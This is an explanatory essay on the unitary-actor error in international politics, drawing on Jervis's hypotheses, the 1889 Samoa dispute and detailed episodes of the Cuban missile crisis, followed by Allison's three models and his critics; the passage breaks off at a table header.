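# The unitary-actor error: perceiving adversaries as more centralized and coordinated than they are

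## What the error is and how it leads to conflict

The unitary-actor error is overestimating how far a rival's acts come from one decision-maker or one plan. Someone who makes it may mistake an accident for a provocation, or a quarrel between two departments for a clever manoeuvre. Political scientists have studied the error mostly in governments, because governments that misread each other can end up at war. People also make it about companies, unions and political parties, and may come to make it about large groups of AI agents. The American political scientist Robert Jervis stated the error as a general hypothesis in 1968.

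*Hypotheses on Misperception* (Jervis, 1968) includes a case from Samoa. In the late 1880s the United States, Germany and Britain all held treaty rights in the islands, where rival Samoan parties were fighting over the kingship. In Jervis's account, the governments in Washington and Berlin were trying to settle their dispute while their agents in Samoa behaved provocatively. This sharpened the local quarrel. It also made the leaders on each side more suspicious of the other, because they tended to assume that their own agents were obeying instructions and that whatever the other side's agents did was official policy.

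The diplomatic letters of the time show how this worked. In *Prince von Bismarck to Baron von Zedtwitz*, a note that reached the State Department in December 1887, the German chancellor Bismarck complained of the "anti-German attitude" of Harold Sewall, the American consul-general at Apia. He added that Sewall's predecessors had given the same trouble "on all occasions", and cited seven years of reports. He may have been right about the consuls, but they did the same job in the same small port, with the same German interests in their way, and could easily have developed the same dislike without any order from Washington. By January 1889, according to the New Zealand Herald's *Germany and Samoa*, German officials were accusing the American vice-consul and an American naval captain of instigating a Samoan rising by supplying rifles.

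That same week the German envoy complained that an American named Klein had led a Samoan attack in which fifty Germans were killed or wounded. Secretary of State Bayard replied on 12 January, in *Mr. Bayard to Count von Arco-Valley*, that Klein had never held an American post or acted under American authority. He added that the officials who did hold posts had always been instructed to stay neutral, but the German complaints were about conduct. Bayard cited the neutrality instructions again in his letter of 18 January.

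The next day the German consul at Apia, Dr Knappe, proclaimed a state of war and threatened to punish anyone of any nationality who helped the rebels under martial law. News from Apia had to go by ship to Auckland before anyone could telegraph it, so Bayard learned of the proclamation only on 31 January. A day later Pendleton reported from Berlin, in *Mr. Pendleton to Mr. Bayard*, that the German foreign secretary regretted the declaration of martial law over foreigners, called it contrary to instructions and had rebuked Knappe for it. This was a disavowal, a statement by leaders that they did not order an act and that it does not express their policy. It covered only part of what Knappe had done. Bismarck later went further and denied that the government had empowered Knappe to declare war at all, although the government had itself announced a state of war to Washington earlier in January.

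The Samoa case illustrates the error but does not test it, because Jervis gives it only a few sentences and the letters were written by governments with every reason to deny responsibility. He also lists it under his Hypothesis 7, which concerns mistakes about one's own side rather than about an adversary. It holds that leaders often fail to realize that an action meant to convey a certain image has not gone as planned, for instance because a representative ignored instructions.

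Jervis states the mistake about the other side as Hypothesis 9, that actors tend to see the behaviour of others as "more centralized, disciplined, and coordinated than it is". He divides it into two parts. People fit too many complex events into one pattern and are reluctant to admit that their theory of the rival doesn't explain some incidents. They also think others are more united than they are, and so underestimate how much of a rival's policy results from internal bargaining, internal misunderstanding or subordinates who do not follow instructions. The two parts can occur separately. An observer may know that a government is divided and still see three unrelated border incidents as part of one plan, or may see no pattern in the incidents and still assume that the cabinet is united.

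Jervis thought people outside diplomacy made this error too. In a footnote he cites work on labour disputes, where each side may wrongly believe that union headquarters or the company's central office controls the other side's negotiators. He also cites a study of the US House of Representatives in which Democrats and Republicans each tended to see the other party as more disciplined, though both could not be right.

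Jervis took the idea further in his 1976 book, *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*. Extracts in Domsalla's *Perception and Misperception in International Politics Precis* include a longer list of what observers miss: accidents, coincidences, unintended consequences, small causes with large effects, and incompetence ("Like confusion, stupidity is rarely given its due"). Leaders also overestimate how far their foreign counterparts have the information and authority to impose their wishes on every part of their own governments. Jervis also turned the Samoan observation into a general claim. Leaders know that their own policy results from bargaining, but unless they have evidence to the contrary, they assume that their agents carry it out as instructed. This is a milder version of the error they make about rivals, and the two errors make each other worse.

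### Four questions in one

When something alarming happens, an observer usually asks "why did they do that?" The observer is then assuming that the person who acted meant to do it, that the leaders authorized it, that it was part of a plan, and that one decision-maker directs the whole group. Some of these assumptions can be true when others are false, as four simple cases show.

| Case | Meant? | Authorized by the leaders? | Part of a plan? | One decision-maker? |
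|---|---|---|---|---|
| A military pilot gets lost and crosses a border | No | The flight, but not the crossing | No | Possibly |
| An officer opens fire against orders | Yes | No | Not the leaders' plan | On paper |
| One ministry offers talks while another moves troops | Yes, both acts | Each minister authorized one act | Two plans | No |
| Two allies go on alert after the same warning, without consulting | Yes, both acts | Yes, in each capital | No joint plan | No |

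Even the most tightly run government can have a pilot who gets lost and crosses a border by mistake. An observer can therefore infer little about whether a particular crossing was deliberate from proof that the government's leaders are firmly in charge. People often make this inference anyway, reasoning that because nothing happens there without permission, the crossing was no accident. Jervis remarks that Soviet leaders seemed to hold an extreme version of this view, that nothing at all is accidental.

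The disobedient officer's case invites a different mistake. The observer correctly sees that the fire is aimed and deliberate, but can then easily assume that the capital ordered it. Both this case and the pilot's are stray acts, meaning acts by part of a group that its leaders did not order, whether through accident, misunderstanding or a subordinate's own initiative.

When one ministry offers talks and another moves troops, both acts are official. An observer who reports that "the government" did both has the facts right, but no one chose to combine them.

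The allies look the most coordinated of all, but they have not communicated with each other. They acted alike because both had the same warning. This is correlated behaviour, which comes from a shared cause and needs no arrangement. If they had first agreed to go on alert together, that would have been coordination, where the parts of a group adjust their acts to one another towards a shared end. Even then, nobody would have been in command of both. Central direction goes further than coordination because it requires one authority that decides what the parts do, and the parts must carry out its decisions.

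Strictly speaking, the unitary-actor error is an exaggerated answer to the questions about the plan and the decision-maker. People usually arrive at it through mistakes about intention and authority. The answers to these questions come in degrees, as Knappe's case shows. He acted intentionally, but it is harder to say whether he had the authority to act. The German government had told Washington of a state of war before he proclaimed one, but afterwards denied authorizing him to declare war or martial law. A single government in Berlin could certainly rebuke him, but it could not supervise him from day to day because the nearest telegraph was a sea voyage from Apia.

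### When it is no mistake to treat a state as one actor

When scholars and officials say "Germany wanted" or "Moscow decided", most are using a unitary-actor model, a deliberate simplification that treats a group as one decision-maker with one set of goals. This use of the model is not an error. Levy's *Misperception and the Causes of War* (1983) cites a scholar who argues for assuming a single dominant decision-maker and builds a theory of war on that assumption. Such phrases are hard to avoid in writing about foreign policy. Even Allison's *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, an article famous for attacking the habit, begins by referring to "the choices and actions of national governments".

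Someone using the unitary-actor model claims only that, for the question at hand, the inside of the rival government can be left out. That may be true when the question is whether the rival will defend a province if invaded, but false when it is who ordered a shot last night, so a careful user drops the model when the question changes. Someone making the error believes that the rival really is unified, and so distrusts news of a disobedient officer or a divided cabinet, or takes it as part of a deception. Observers can find it hard to tell the two people apart because both describe the rival in the same words. Analysts can also lose track of the difference in their own thinking if they adopt the model for convenience and, after some years, forget that they did.

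### From a stray act to a spiral

Suppose the lost pilot flies for country B and has flown over country A. B's leaders ordered a routine patrol and believe the flight was routine.

Officials in A's capital ask what B hoped to gain. Because they take for granted that B acted deliberately, they can always find an answer, such as that B was testing the radar or showing contempt. Jervis describes other tendencies that reinforce this reading. Leaders overestimate other states' hostility more often than they underestimate it, and when another state's act injures them, they attribute it to that state's motives.

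A then responds, for example by putting its air defences on alert and moving fighters to the border. Its leaders regard this as purely defensive and, since they are hiding nothing, assume that B can see that it is. But as far as B's leaders know, they have done nothing, so the only cause they can find for A's alert is hostility. If A mentions an intrusion, it sounds to them like a pretext. They respond by reinforcing the border.

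This is very weak evidence that B is aggressive, because a frightened B would have done the same, but it looks like confirmation because A's leaders expected an aggressive B to do exactly this. Jervis's last hypothesis is the general point that people overlook that evidence which fits their theory may fit other theories just as well. To explain why the mistake is so hard to notice, he quotes the historian Herbert Butterfield, who wrote that you feel your own fear vividly but "you cannot enter into the other man's counter-fear", since you know that you mean him no harm.

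In a spiral of hostility, each side sees the other's precautions as threats and responds with new precautions. Jervis's 1976 book contrasts this spiral with the theory of deterrence. According to MIT OpenCourseWare course notes, both theories explain war by policies that states adopt in the false hope of making others comply, but they assume opposite misperceptions. In the spiral, each side overestimates the other's hostility, whereas in the deterrence account an aggressor underestimates the defender's resolve.

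The usual textbook spiral begins with something leaders chose, such as buying weapons, so they can work out why their neighbour is nervous. A spiral that begins with something they did not choose, such as a pilot getting lost, is arguably worse, because the government may not know that there is anything to explain.

Such cases are also hard to study afterwards, because B may have become hostile by the time it has reinforced its border. A's belief is then true, although it was false when A acted on it. Levy warns that a conflict spiral can result from a misperception and can also be taken as evidence about whether there was one. The analyst has to establish when A held the belief and whether it was accurate at that time.

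None of this makes war inevitable. Pendleton, the American minister in Berlin, was about to raise Knappe's proclamation with the foreign office on Bayard's instructions when the Germans disavowed it unprompted, so he held the complaint back. An American admiral already had orders to sail for Apia, but the two countries did not fight. Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, is also cautious about the larger claim that misperception causes war. Underestimates of hostility have led to war as well as overestimates, and archives cannot settle whether a given war would have been avoided if leaders had seen each other correctly. A stray act can, but need not, lead to conflict, and the incidents of October 1962 came uncomfortably close to doing so.

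Leaders also depend on analysts, who can make the error before any minister sees their work. In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, which the CIA published for government readers, Heuer (1999) took the idea from Jervis and listed four consequences of assuming that a foreign government follows a logical, centrally directed plan. The list is based on an experienced officer's reasoning, not on measured results, but each consequence follows readily from the assumption.

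The most obvious consequence of this error is failed prediction. An analyst who has inferred a plan expects the next step in it, but if the behaviour came from bargaining or confusion, there is no next step. Analysts also draw far-reaching conclusions from isolated remarks or acts by officials who may be speaking only for themselves. They overestimate how much influence the United States has over the other government, presumably because they reason that if one person decides everything, persuading or frightening that person is enough. When that person agrees and nothing changes, the analyst may conclude that the promise was a lie, though the same thing would happen if the leader could not control the army.

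Heuer's remaining consequence is that observers read inconsistency as duplicity. Weak leadership, vacillation and bargaining between departments all produce contradictory policies. To someone who assumes a single directing mind, the contradictions look like "duplicity and Machiavellian maneuvers". If one ministry offers talks while another moves troops, the offer looks like cover for the troop movements. This is probably the most damaging consequence on the list, because observers then take both consistent and inconsistent acts as signs of a plan, and evidence that ought to correct the belief does not. They can discount a disavowal in the same way. On this view, Berlin's statement about Knappe was just what a government would say if it wanted to keep its war in Samoa and avoid a quarrel with Washington.

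## Stray incidents taken for policy: the Cuban missile crisis

On 14 October 1962 an American U-2 spy plane photographed sites in Cuba where Soviet troops were installing nuclear missiles that could reach much of the United States. President John F. Kennedy learned of them two days later and gathered advisers in what became the Executive Committee of the National Security Council, or ExComm. On 22 October he announced a naval blockade of Cuba and demanded that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, remove the missiles. If the blockade failed, he meant to bomb the sites and probably to invade. About 43,000 Soviet personnel were in Cuba, according to *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* (Morgan 2023), a review of the scholarship. Moscow had shipped 164 nuclear warheads there, and Kennedy's advisers did not know that 104 of them were for short-range weapons that could be used against an invading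 army. Khrushchev agreed on 28 October to withdraw the missiles. In return Kennedy promised publicly not to invade Cuba, and secretly to remove American Jupiter missiles from Turkey.

Most of the events that bear on the unitary-actor error happened on Saturday 27 October. Historians know unusually well how US leaders interpreted them, because Kennedy taped the ExComm's meetings. Welch and Blight note in *The Eleventh Hour of the Cuban Missile Crisis* that nobody else in the room knew about the taping, except possibly his brother Robert, the attorney general. So the advisers were not talking for posterity, although Kennedy may have been. The evidence about Khrushchev's thinking is thinner, and much of it comes from letters he wrote to put pressure on Kennedy.

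### A lost pilot over Chukotka

Captain Charles Maultsby took off from Alaska in a U-2 at four in the morning, Washington time, to fly to the North Pole and back. He was collecting air samples to help the Americans monitor Soviet atmospheric nuclear tests. According to the National Security Archive (2008), which draws on research by the journalist Michael Dobbs, the northern lights dazzled him about halfway to the Pole, and he had trouble taking his bearings from the stars. At about noon, when he should have been landing in Alaska, he crossed into Soviet airspace over the Chukotka peninsula, on the other side of the Bering Strait.

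Soviet MiG fighters took off from two bases to intercept Maultsby but could not shoot him down. The air defence command in Alaska sent up two F-102 fighters to guide him home and intercept the MiGs. In an article for HistoryNet, Dobbs writes that the F-102s were carrying nuclear air-to-air missiles because of the crisis alert. Maultsby ran out of fuel, glided back across the Bering Sea and landed at Kotzebue, on the western tip of Alaska, at 2:25 p.m.

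The Air Force had ordered the flight, but nobody had ordered Maultsby to enter Soviet airspace. Nobody senior had much to do even with the flight. Maultsby's own commander, Colonel John Des Portes, learned that he had gone to the Pole only when Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers and missiles, telephoned to ask what Des Portes was doing with a plane over Russia. The command's officers could follow both Maultsby and the MiGs by listening to Soviet air defence traffic. But nobody told Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, until 1:41 p.m., and Kennedy heard four minutes later, when Maultsby had already left Soviet airspace. An observer in Moscow who pictured Kennedy following the plane's progress, or deciding to send nuclear-armed fighters to meet the MiGs, would have been wrong.

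An Air Force general later remembered McNamara rushing out of a meeting and yelling that this meant war and that the president must get on the hotline to Moscow. The general probably embroidered the story, since the hotline did not exist until after the crisis. According to the Office of the Historian's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 27*, a record of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's meetings, McNamara said he must tell Secretary of State Dean Rusk at once, left the room, and returned five minutes later.

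According to Dobbs, Kennedy responded, "There's always some sonofabitch who doesn't get the word." This is a fair description of large organizations, but it was unfair to Maultsby, who had no order to miss because nobody in Washington had thought of stopping the sampling flights. McNamara cancelled them only after he heard about Maultsby, and by then he had to recall a second U-2 that was already on its way to the Pole.

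The Office of the Historian's *NSC Executive Committee record of action, October 27* records that Rusk told the ExComm the plane had run into navigational difficulties, and that Kennedy decided to say nothing unless the Soviets publicized the incident. Presumably he did not want to draw attention to it. But his silence left Khrushchev to work out for himself why an American military plane had flown over Siberia during a nuclear alert.

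In *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy, October 28, 1962*, Khrushchev (1962) announced that he would dismantle the missiles, then asked about the flight, "What is this: A provocation?" He wrote that an intruding plane "could be easily taken for a nuclear bomber", which might push the Soviet side into "a fateful step".

Khrushchev had an earlier incident in mind. Another U-2 had crossed the Soviet border near Sakhalin at the end of August, and Washington had blamed the weather. Khrushchev conceded that the weather had been bad, but argued that it could not have brought the plane into Soviet airspace if nobody had ordered it to fly nearby. He concluded that the violations were happening "with the knowledge of the Pentagon". The Pentagon did know that it was sending planes close to the Soviet Union, but it does not follow that it knew about the crossings. Ordering pilots to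 fly near a border makes unintended crossings more likely.

Khrushchev reasoned in much the same way about a boat that had shelled Havana. He had heard that irresponsible Cuban exiles were to blame. "Perhaps so", he wrote, but someone must have given them the weapons, and with so many American ships in the area a pirate vessel could hardly have escaped notice. He inferred that the Americans had allowed the attack because they could have seen and prevented it, which is weak reasoning about a busy navy. But he had some reason to be suspicious. The CIA had planned the exiles' failed invasion at the Bay of Pigs in 1961, and Morgan recounts that it was running a secret programme to topple or kill Fidel Castro, the Cuban leader.

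It is harder to say whether Khrushchev took Maultsby's flight for the prelude to an attack. Kornbluh writes that the Kremlin interpreted it as a provocation and that it raised the alarm about an American attack. But Khrushchev could have written the same letter if he had guessed that the pilot was lost and saw a chance to complain. He asked a question rather than making an accusation, and wrote only that the plane could be taken for a nuclear bomber, not that anyone had taken it for one. He also settled the crisis in the same letter, though fear of an imminent attack would have given him reason to do that too. The ExComm transcripts record only what Americans said about the flight. A historian would need to know what Soviet air defence commanders told Khrushchev, and when. The letter is good evidence only that he considered a deliberate provocation possible, or wanted Kennedy to think he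 did.

Kennedy (1962), in *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev*, disavowed the crossing that afternoon. He explained that the plane had no weapons or cameras, that it had been sampling air and that the pilot had made a serious navigational error, and he expressed regret. His explanation was essentially true, but it simplified what had happened. Kennedy said the pilot returned to his home base with radio guidance, when in fact he had glided without fuel to a different airfield, and he did not mention the nuclear-armed fighters.

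### The shooting down of Anderson's U-2

At 2:03 p.m., twenty-two minutes after McNamara heard about Maultsby, an officer told the Joint Chiefs that another U-2 was overdue from a flight over the island. A Soviet surface-to-air missile had hit it near Banes, in eastern Cuba, and killed the pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson.

Khrushchev had forbidden his forces to shoot at U-2s because he expected the Americans to retaliate. In Morgan's account, a missile crew tracking Anderson's plane worried that his photographs would be useful in the invasion everyone expected, and called headquarters. The Soviet commander in Cuba, General Issa Pliyev, was out, and his deputy, Lieutenant General Grechko, gave permission to fire. Unredacted's *Document Friday* (2010) gives a more specific motive, the fear that the plane would discover nuclear cruise missiles near the American naval base at Guantánamo. The Soviet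 defence minister later told Pliyev that the action had been "too hasty", but punished nobody.

Cuban gunners were also firing at low-flying American planes that day. They were obeying Castro, who commanded a separate army and had made his own decision. Castro and the Soviet officers both expected an invasion within days, which is probably enough to explain why both began shooting on the same Saturday. Much of what looked coordinated from Washington may have been separate reactions to the same expected invasion.

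The ExComm got the news late in the afternoon. *October 27, 1962* (Bundy and Blight, 1987) published the discussion from tapes that McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, had transcribed himself. Kennedy asked how to reconcile Khrushchev's conciliatory message of the night before with this "change of orders". McNamara did not know how to interpret it. John McCone, the director of the CIA, called it "a new order" in defiance of what Khrushchev had said in public. U. Alexis Johnson of the State Department could imagine an undisciplined Cuban anti-aircraft unit opening fire, but he said that for a missile site with a Russian crew to do so "is not any accident".

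Johnson was right that the shootdown was not an accident. He also noticed that two armies were involved and was prepared to believe in a stray act by the Cuban one. But the shot could have been deliberate without being authorized, and nobody in the room seems to have pressed that point. Kennedy and McCone made the mistake more plainly. Soviet crews had let earlier U-2s pass, so the two men correctly inferred an order not to shoot. When a crew did shoot, the two men concluded that the order had changed. But it was still in force, and a deputy commander had violated it.

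The transcript contains almost no discussion of the possibility that Anderson died because an officer in Cuba had decided for himself to fire. Vice President Lyndon Johnson did worry about a similar incident in future. That evening, while talking about sending unarmed planes in at two or three hundred feet, he imagined "some crazy Russian captain" who might "just pull a trigger".

Llewellyn Thompson, the ExComm's adviser on Soviet affairs, changed his view during the day. According to a summary record of the four o'clock meeting reproduced by McGraw Hill, he said that it was impossible to draw any conclusions from the fact that someone had shot at a reconnaissance plane. By the evening, after the Soviets had added the missiles in Turkey to their demands, he told Kennedy that "they've upped the price, and they've upped the action" and recommended that the Americans do the same. Thompson read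 the new demand and the shot as a single campaign, although Khrushchev, who had made the demand, had forbidden the shot.

Kennedy believed that the orders had changed, but he did not retaliate. He had earlier said that the United States would attack any site that shot down a U-2, and McNamara wanted to destroy this one the next morning. Instead, Kennedy ordered the low-level reconnaissance flights to continue without fighter escort. According to the summary record at the JFK Library, he put off deciding whether to return fire until he knew whether the attacks would continue and had heard the Soviet reply to his offer. Waiting was sensible whoever had ordered the shot, because more shots would probably follow if Moscow had adopted a new policy but might not if a single officer had made the decision.

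The Joint Chiefs also decided against attacking the one site, but for a different reason. When General Maxwell Taylor, their chairman, asked whether to destroy it, General Curtis LeMay of the Air Force said no, because they had little to gain and a lot to lose. The Army's chief of staff agreed, fearing that Khrushchev might fire one of his missiles. Taylor objected that they had recommended retaliation for this four days before, though a note in the record says he misremembered. LeMay wanted a full-scale air attack on Cuba by Monday at the latest, and he opposed a small strike because it would open the Americans to retaliation. His objection did not depend on any view about who had given the order to shoot.

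That night Robert Kennedy told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, about the plane. Dobrynin (1962) reported in *Dobrynin's Cable to the Soviet Foreign Ministry* that Kennedy said the military was demanding permission to answer "fire with fire" and that the government would have to agree. The shot, which Khrushchev had not wanted, thus added to the pressure on him to settle.

Khrushchev did not disavow the shooting down of Anderson's plane. In his letter of 28 October he complained about American flights over Cuba, but he did not mention the plane or explain that the crew had fired without his approval. Pliyev's rebuke stayed inside the Soviet military, whereas in 1889 the Germans had told Washington about Knappe's rebuke within a fortnight of his proclamation. A disavowal might have reassured Kennedy, but it would also have meant admitting that Soviet officers in Cuba did not always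 obey Moscow. This would have been awkward, because Khrushchev was reminding Kennedy in the same letter that the missiles were in those officers' hands.

### Depth charges and submarine B-59

Four Soviet submarines had also reached Cuban waters, each with one nuclear torpedo. The Americans knew about the submarines but not the nuclear torpedoes. McNamara told the ExComm on Saturday that the Navy had detected three of the submarines off the American coast and that, as far as anyone knew, they carried no missiles.

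To make a submarine surface, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges, which are about as powerful as a hand grenade. This was policy rather than a stray act, because McNamara had told the Navy to prepare a signalling procedure. Washington sent a description of it to the Kremlin, but Morgan finds no evidence that it reached the submarine captains. Sailors on at least one destroyer also changed the procedure, wrapping the charges in cardboard so that they would sink further and explode right beside the submarine. McNamara had reason to wonder how much control he had. When he and his deputy went to question Admiral George Anderson, the head of the Navy, about the operation, Anderson swore and told them it was none of their business.

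Valentin Savitsky, the captain of submarine B-59, had no contact with Moscow and did not know whether war had begun. The batteries were exhausted, and men were fainting in the heat and foul air. He came close to using his nuclear torpedo, but accounts differ about how close. In Dobbs's article for HistoryNet, Savitsky was still submerged when he shouted "We're going to blast them now!", and his officers calmed him down. In the newer version Morgan gives, he had already surfaced and met searchlights and warning shots from an American patrol plane. He was going below to launch the torpedo when an officer carrying signalling equipment blocked the ladder. The delay gave Vasili Arkhipov, the flotilla's chief of staff, time to persuade him that the Americans were signalling and not attacking.

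The newer version makes a launch somewhat less likely, but Savitsky misread the Americans in both versions. He concluded from the actions of a few ships and one aircraft that he was under attack, perhaps in a war that had already started. He was mainly mistaken about what the Americans intended. He may also have been partly mistaken about what had been authorized, because it is unclear whether the searchlights and warning shots belonged to the procedure that the Navy had described to McNamara. Arkhipov could correct him because he was on the same conning tower and had another explanation for what they both saw and heard.

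If Savitsky had fired his nuclear torpedo, Kennedy would have had to decide whether one captain had acted alone at sea or a Soviet attack had begun. Savitsky would probably have been dead, and Khrushchev would have been as surprised as Kennedy. The ExComm's interpretation of Anderson's death gives little reason to think it would have guessed right.

### A scheduled missile test and some false alarms

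The political scientist Scott Sagan describes a more bureaucratic incident in *The Limits of Safety*, his 1993 book on accidents with American nuclear weapons. On 26 October the Air Force launched an Atlas intercontinental missile, without a nuclear warhead, from Vandenberg Air Force Base in California over the Pacific. The Air Force had scheduled the test before the crisis, and nobody stopped it. Meanwhile it had been fitting nuclear warheads to other missiles at the same base. Soviet intelligence officers who knew about the warheads and then learned of a launch would have had good reason for alarm.

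Khrushchev does not mention the test in his letter of 28 October, and he may never have heard of it. The test therefore shows that an organization can produce a threatening coincidence by following its timetable, but not that anyone misread the coincidence. Sagan thinks such incidents are normal in large organizations with many closely linked parts, and that blaming them on a few careless people is a mistake. Allison similarly attributes the missing camouflage at the Soviet missile sites to routine.

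Dobbs lists several more. A guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for a Soviet saboteur and triggered the alarm for fighters in Wisconsin to take off. When a truck in a Soviet convoy taking cruise missiles towards Guantánamo fell into a ravine at night, men in the other trucks thought they were under attack. American air defence radars appeared to detect a missile launch in the Gulf of Mexico, but the cause was a computer fault. These people were on alert and expecting an attack, as Savitsky was, which made it easy to see one. They were not exaggerating how united a rival was, since the rival had not done anything.

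### Khrushchev's two letters

The ExComm was too quick to assume that Moscow had ordered the attack that killed Anderson, and some of its members also believed too readily that the Soviet leadership was divided.

On Friday 26 October, Khrushchev sent Kennedy a long, rambling private letter (Khrushchev, 1962, *Department of State Telegram Transmitting Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy*). At the end, he suggested that he would withdraw the missiles if the United States promised never to invade Cuba. The next day, in a more businesslike letter, he also demanded that the Americans take their missiles out of Turkey (Khrushchev, 1962, *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy, October 27, 1962*). He sent a copy of this second letter to U Thant, the acting secretary-general of the United Nations, and had Moscow radio broadcast it.

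The ExComm could not understand why the terms had changed overnight. Bundy thought hard-line colleagues had overruled Khrushchev. This theory had some support, because Thompson believed Khrushchev had written the private letter himself and sent it without clearing it with anyone. Lyndon Johnson wondered whether somebody was forcing Khrushchev "to up his ante", or whether he was just seeing if he could get more. Another theory was that the Soviets were on a "dual track", with a private offer that they meant and a public one to cause confusion and add pressure. Thompson's alternative to Bundy's theory was the best guess of the day. The journalist Walter Lippmann and the Austrian foreign minister had both just publicly proposed a missile trade, and Thompson thought the Soviets might have taken this for a hint from Washington.

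In 1987 Bundy and Blight still considered the connection between the letters a mystery. According to Morgan, scholars are now sure that Khrushchev wrote both. After sending the private letter, he read a translation of Lippmann's column, decided that he could get the missiles in Turkey removed as well, and wrote again. If he thought that Lippmann was speaking for Kennedy, he may have made the unitary-actor error himself by taking a columnist's idea for the government's. But an American official may have given Lippmann the idea with Kennedy's approval, though this is unproven.

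Bundy made the opposite mistake. He saw two inconsistent letters and inferred two decision-makers, when a single decision-maker had changed his mind. The analysts Heuer warned about would have taken the same inconsistency for a trick. Both readings rest on the assumption that one person acting sincerely would have been consistent.

Kennedy could respond without knowing which theory was right. "Let's say he has changed it," he told Bundy. "This is his latest position." He offered a promise not to invade Cuba in a formal letter, and had his brother secretly tell Dobrynin that the missiles would leave Turkey within four or five months. Together, the two offers answered both of Khrushchev's letters, and they would also have been reasonable to make to a divided leadership.

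### Where people made the error

| Event | Who read it | Their reading | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-2 near Sakhalin, August | Khrushchev | The Pentagon knew about the violation | Right about the flight, probably wrong about the crossing |
| Maultsby's U-2 | Khrushchev | Possibly a provocation | Unsettled |
| Anderson's U-2 | Kennedy, McCone and, by evening, Thompson | Moscow had changed its orders | Unitary-actor error |
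| Signals to B-59 | Savitsky | An attack | Mistake about intention, which Arkhipov corrected |
| Vandenberg test | Nobody, as far as is known | None | No evidence either way |
| Khrushchev's two letters | Bundy | Colleagues had overruled Khrushchev | The opposite mistake |

When an American plane went astray, Kennedy thought of someone who had not got the word, but when a Soviet crew fired against orders, he asked that same afternoon why the orders had changed. The main difference was that he knew he had not sent Maultsby to Siberia but could not know what Khrushchev had told Pliyev. Jervis's Hypothesis 9 predicts this. Jervis's later claim, that leaders assume their own agents are carrying out instructions, fits Kennedy less well, because he had commanded a torpedo boat in the Second World War and had come away believing, as Dobbs reports, that "the military always screws up". He did not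 apply that belief to the Soviet military in this case.

Although this was only one day and a small group of men, hardly anyone escaped the error or its consequences by reasoning well about how the other side was organized. Arkhipov came closest, but he was judging what the ships around him were doing, not how Washington worked. The Joint Chiefs left the missile site alone because they feared retaliation for a small strike. Kennedy had the wrong explanation but gave himself a day to find out. He said on Saturday night that if the Cubans or Soviets fired on American planes again on Sunday, and no satisfactory answer came, he would consider destroying all the anti-aircraft missile sites in Cuba on Monday. Khrushchev's acceptance reached Washington on Sunday morning, so Kennedy never had to decide how to interpret a second shot.

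## Several decision-makers taken for one

### Why nobody hid the missiles

A U-2 was able to find and photograph the missile sites in Cuba because the Soviet crews had hardly tried to hide them. This was odd, because the same government had carefully hidden the shipment. Soldiers crossed the Atlantic below deck, and the crews unloaded at night and drove the missiles inland along closed roads. But they then set up the launchers in the open, in a layout that American photo interpreters knew from the Soviet Union, and put up camouflage only after Kennedy announced the discovery.

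Anyone who assumes a single decision-maker has to find one purpose that explains both the secrecy and the carelessness. Allison thought the assumption was the problem, because a government is "a conglomerate of large organizations and political actors". He set out three models of how governments act, first in his paper on the crisis and then in his book *Essence of Decision* (1971).

Model I is the unitary-actor model with rationality added: one chooser has goals, considers the options and picks the best. Khrushchev might have left the sites bare because he wanted the Americans to find them and offer him something in exchange, but then he would have had no reason to ship the missiles secretly, or to let his foreign minister mislead Kennedy in person four days after the photographs. A better Model I answer is that he was gambling on speed. No U-2 had flown over that part of Cuba for more than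 a month, and he may have hoped to have the missiles ready before the next one came. It is less clear what he gained by leaving off the nets, which the crews put up within days once the secret was out.

In Model II, leaders decide what to do, but large organizations do it in the ways they already know. Allison argued that the Soviet intelligence services ran the shipping and kept it secret, as they did everything. The missile troops then built the sites as they built them at home, where nobody used camouflage. So there may have been no decision against camouflage. This explains the combination of secret shipping and uncamouflaged sites better than any of the purposes does, though *Rethinking Allison's Models* (Bendor and Hammond, 1992) points out that the Soviets may also have had sound engineering reasons for the layout.

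Model III treats policy as the result of bargaining between officials who want different things and have unequal power. It was hard to apply to the Soviet side in 1971, because Western scholars knew almost nothing about arguments inside the Kremlin. Later Soviet recollections help a little. An inspection party that visited Cuba in the early summer of 1962 reported that palm trees would hide the missiles. Officers who knew how much equipment surrounds a missile thought the report absurd. One member of the party, Marshal Sergei Biryuzov, had just taken charge of the rocket forces and presumably didn't want to begin by telling Khrushchev that his plan was unworkable.

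All of this could be true at once. Khrushchev may have gambled on speed because he believed the report about the palm trees, while the crews followed their manual. But the models differ on what an American analyst could have learned from the photographs. The bare sites are a clue to what Khrushchev wanted if he chose to leave them that way, but they reveal almost nothing about his intentions if the crews were following a routine. In that case, an analyst who sees a purpose in them is imagining it.

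### Allison's critics

The political scientist Stephen Krasner replied in *Are Bureaucracies Important? (Or Allison Wonderland)* (1972) that Allison had badly underrated the president. A president appoints the heads of departments, decides which of them to listen to and can overrule them. Departments get their way mainly on matters he is not attending to, and what he attends to depends on what he cares about. Krasner also objected on political grounds that if policy is nobody's choice, voters cannot hold anyone responsible for it.

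Krasner's argument is persuasive about the blockade, since Kennedy chose the members of the ExComm himself and followed every step. It is less persuasive about the camouflage. Khrushchev could have ordered nets, but he would have had to think of them first, just as someone in Washington would have had to think of the air-sampling flight that strayed over Chukotka. The argument is perhaps most useful as a guide to where an observer should expect central direction, namely on the few matters a leader is known to be watching.

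Bendor and Hammond criticized the logic of Allison's models. They sorted models of policymaking by how many decision-makers there are, whether these share goals, how rational they are and how much they know. This gives twelve kinds of model. Allison's Models II and III both fit the kind with many imperfectly rational people who have conflicting goals and incomplete information, so it is hard to tell which assumption explains a result. Bendor and Hammond also thought Allison should have considered people who want the same thing but fail to coordinate because each sees only part of the situation. The uncamouflaged missile sites may well be an example, since they could have happened without anyone being disloyal or selfish.

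They also complained that Model I was too easy to beat. Allison's rational actor seems to have one goal, makes one choice, faces no uncertainty and hardly considers what the opponent will do in reply. To show what a better version could do, they described a small game in which the Soviet Union decides whether to put missiles in Cuba and the United States decides how closely to inspect. The Soviets want to install missiles only if the inspection is casual. The American payoffs, which are only illustrative, are:

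| | Missiles in Cuba | No missiles |
|---|---|---|
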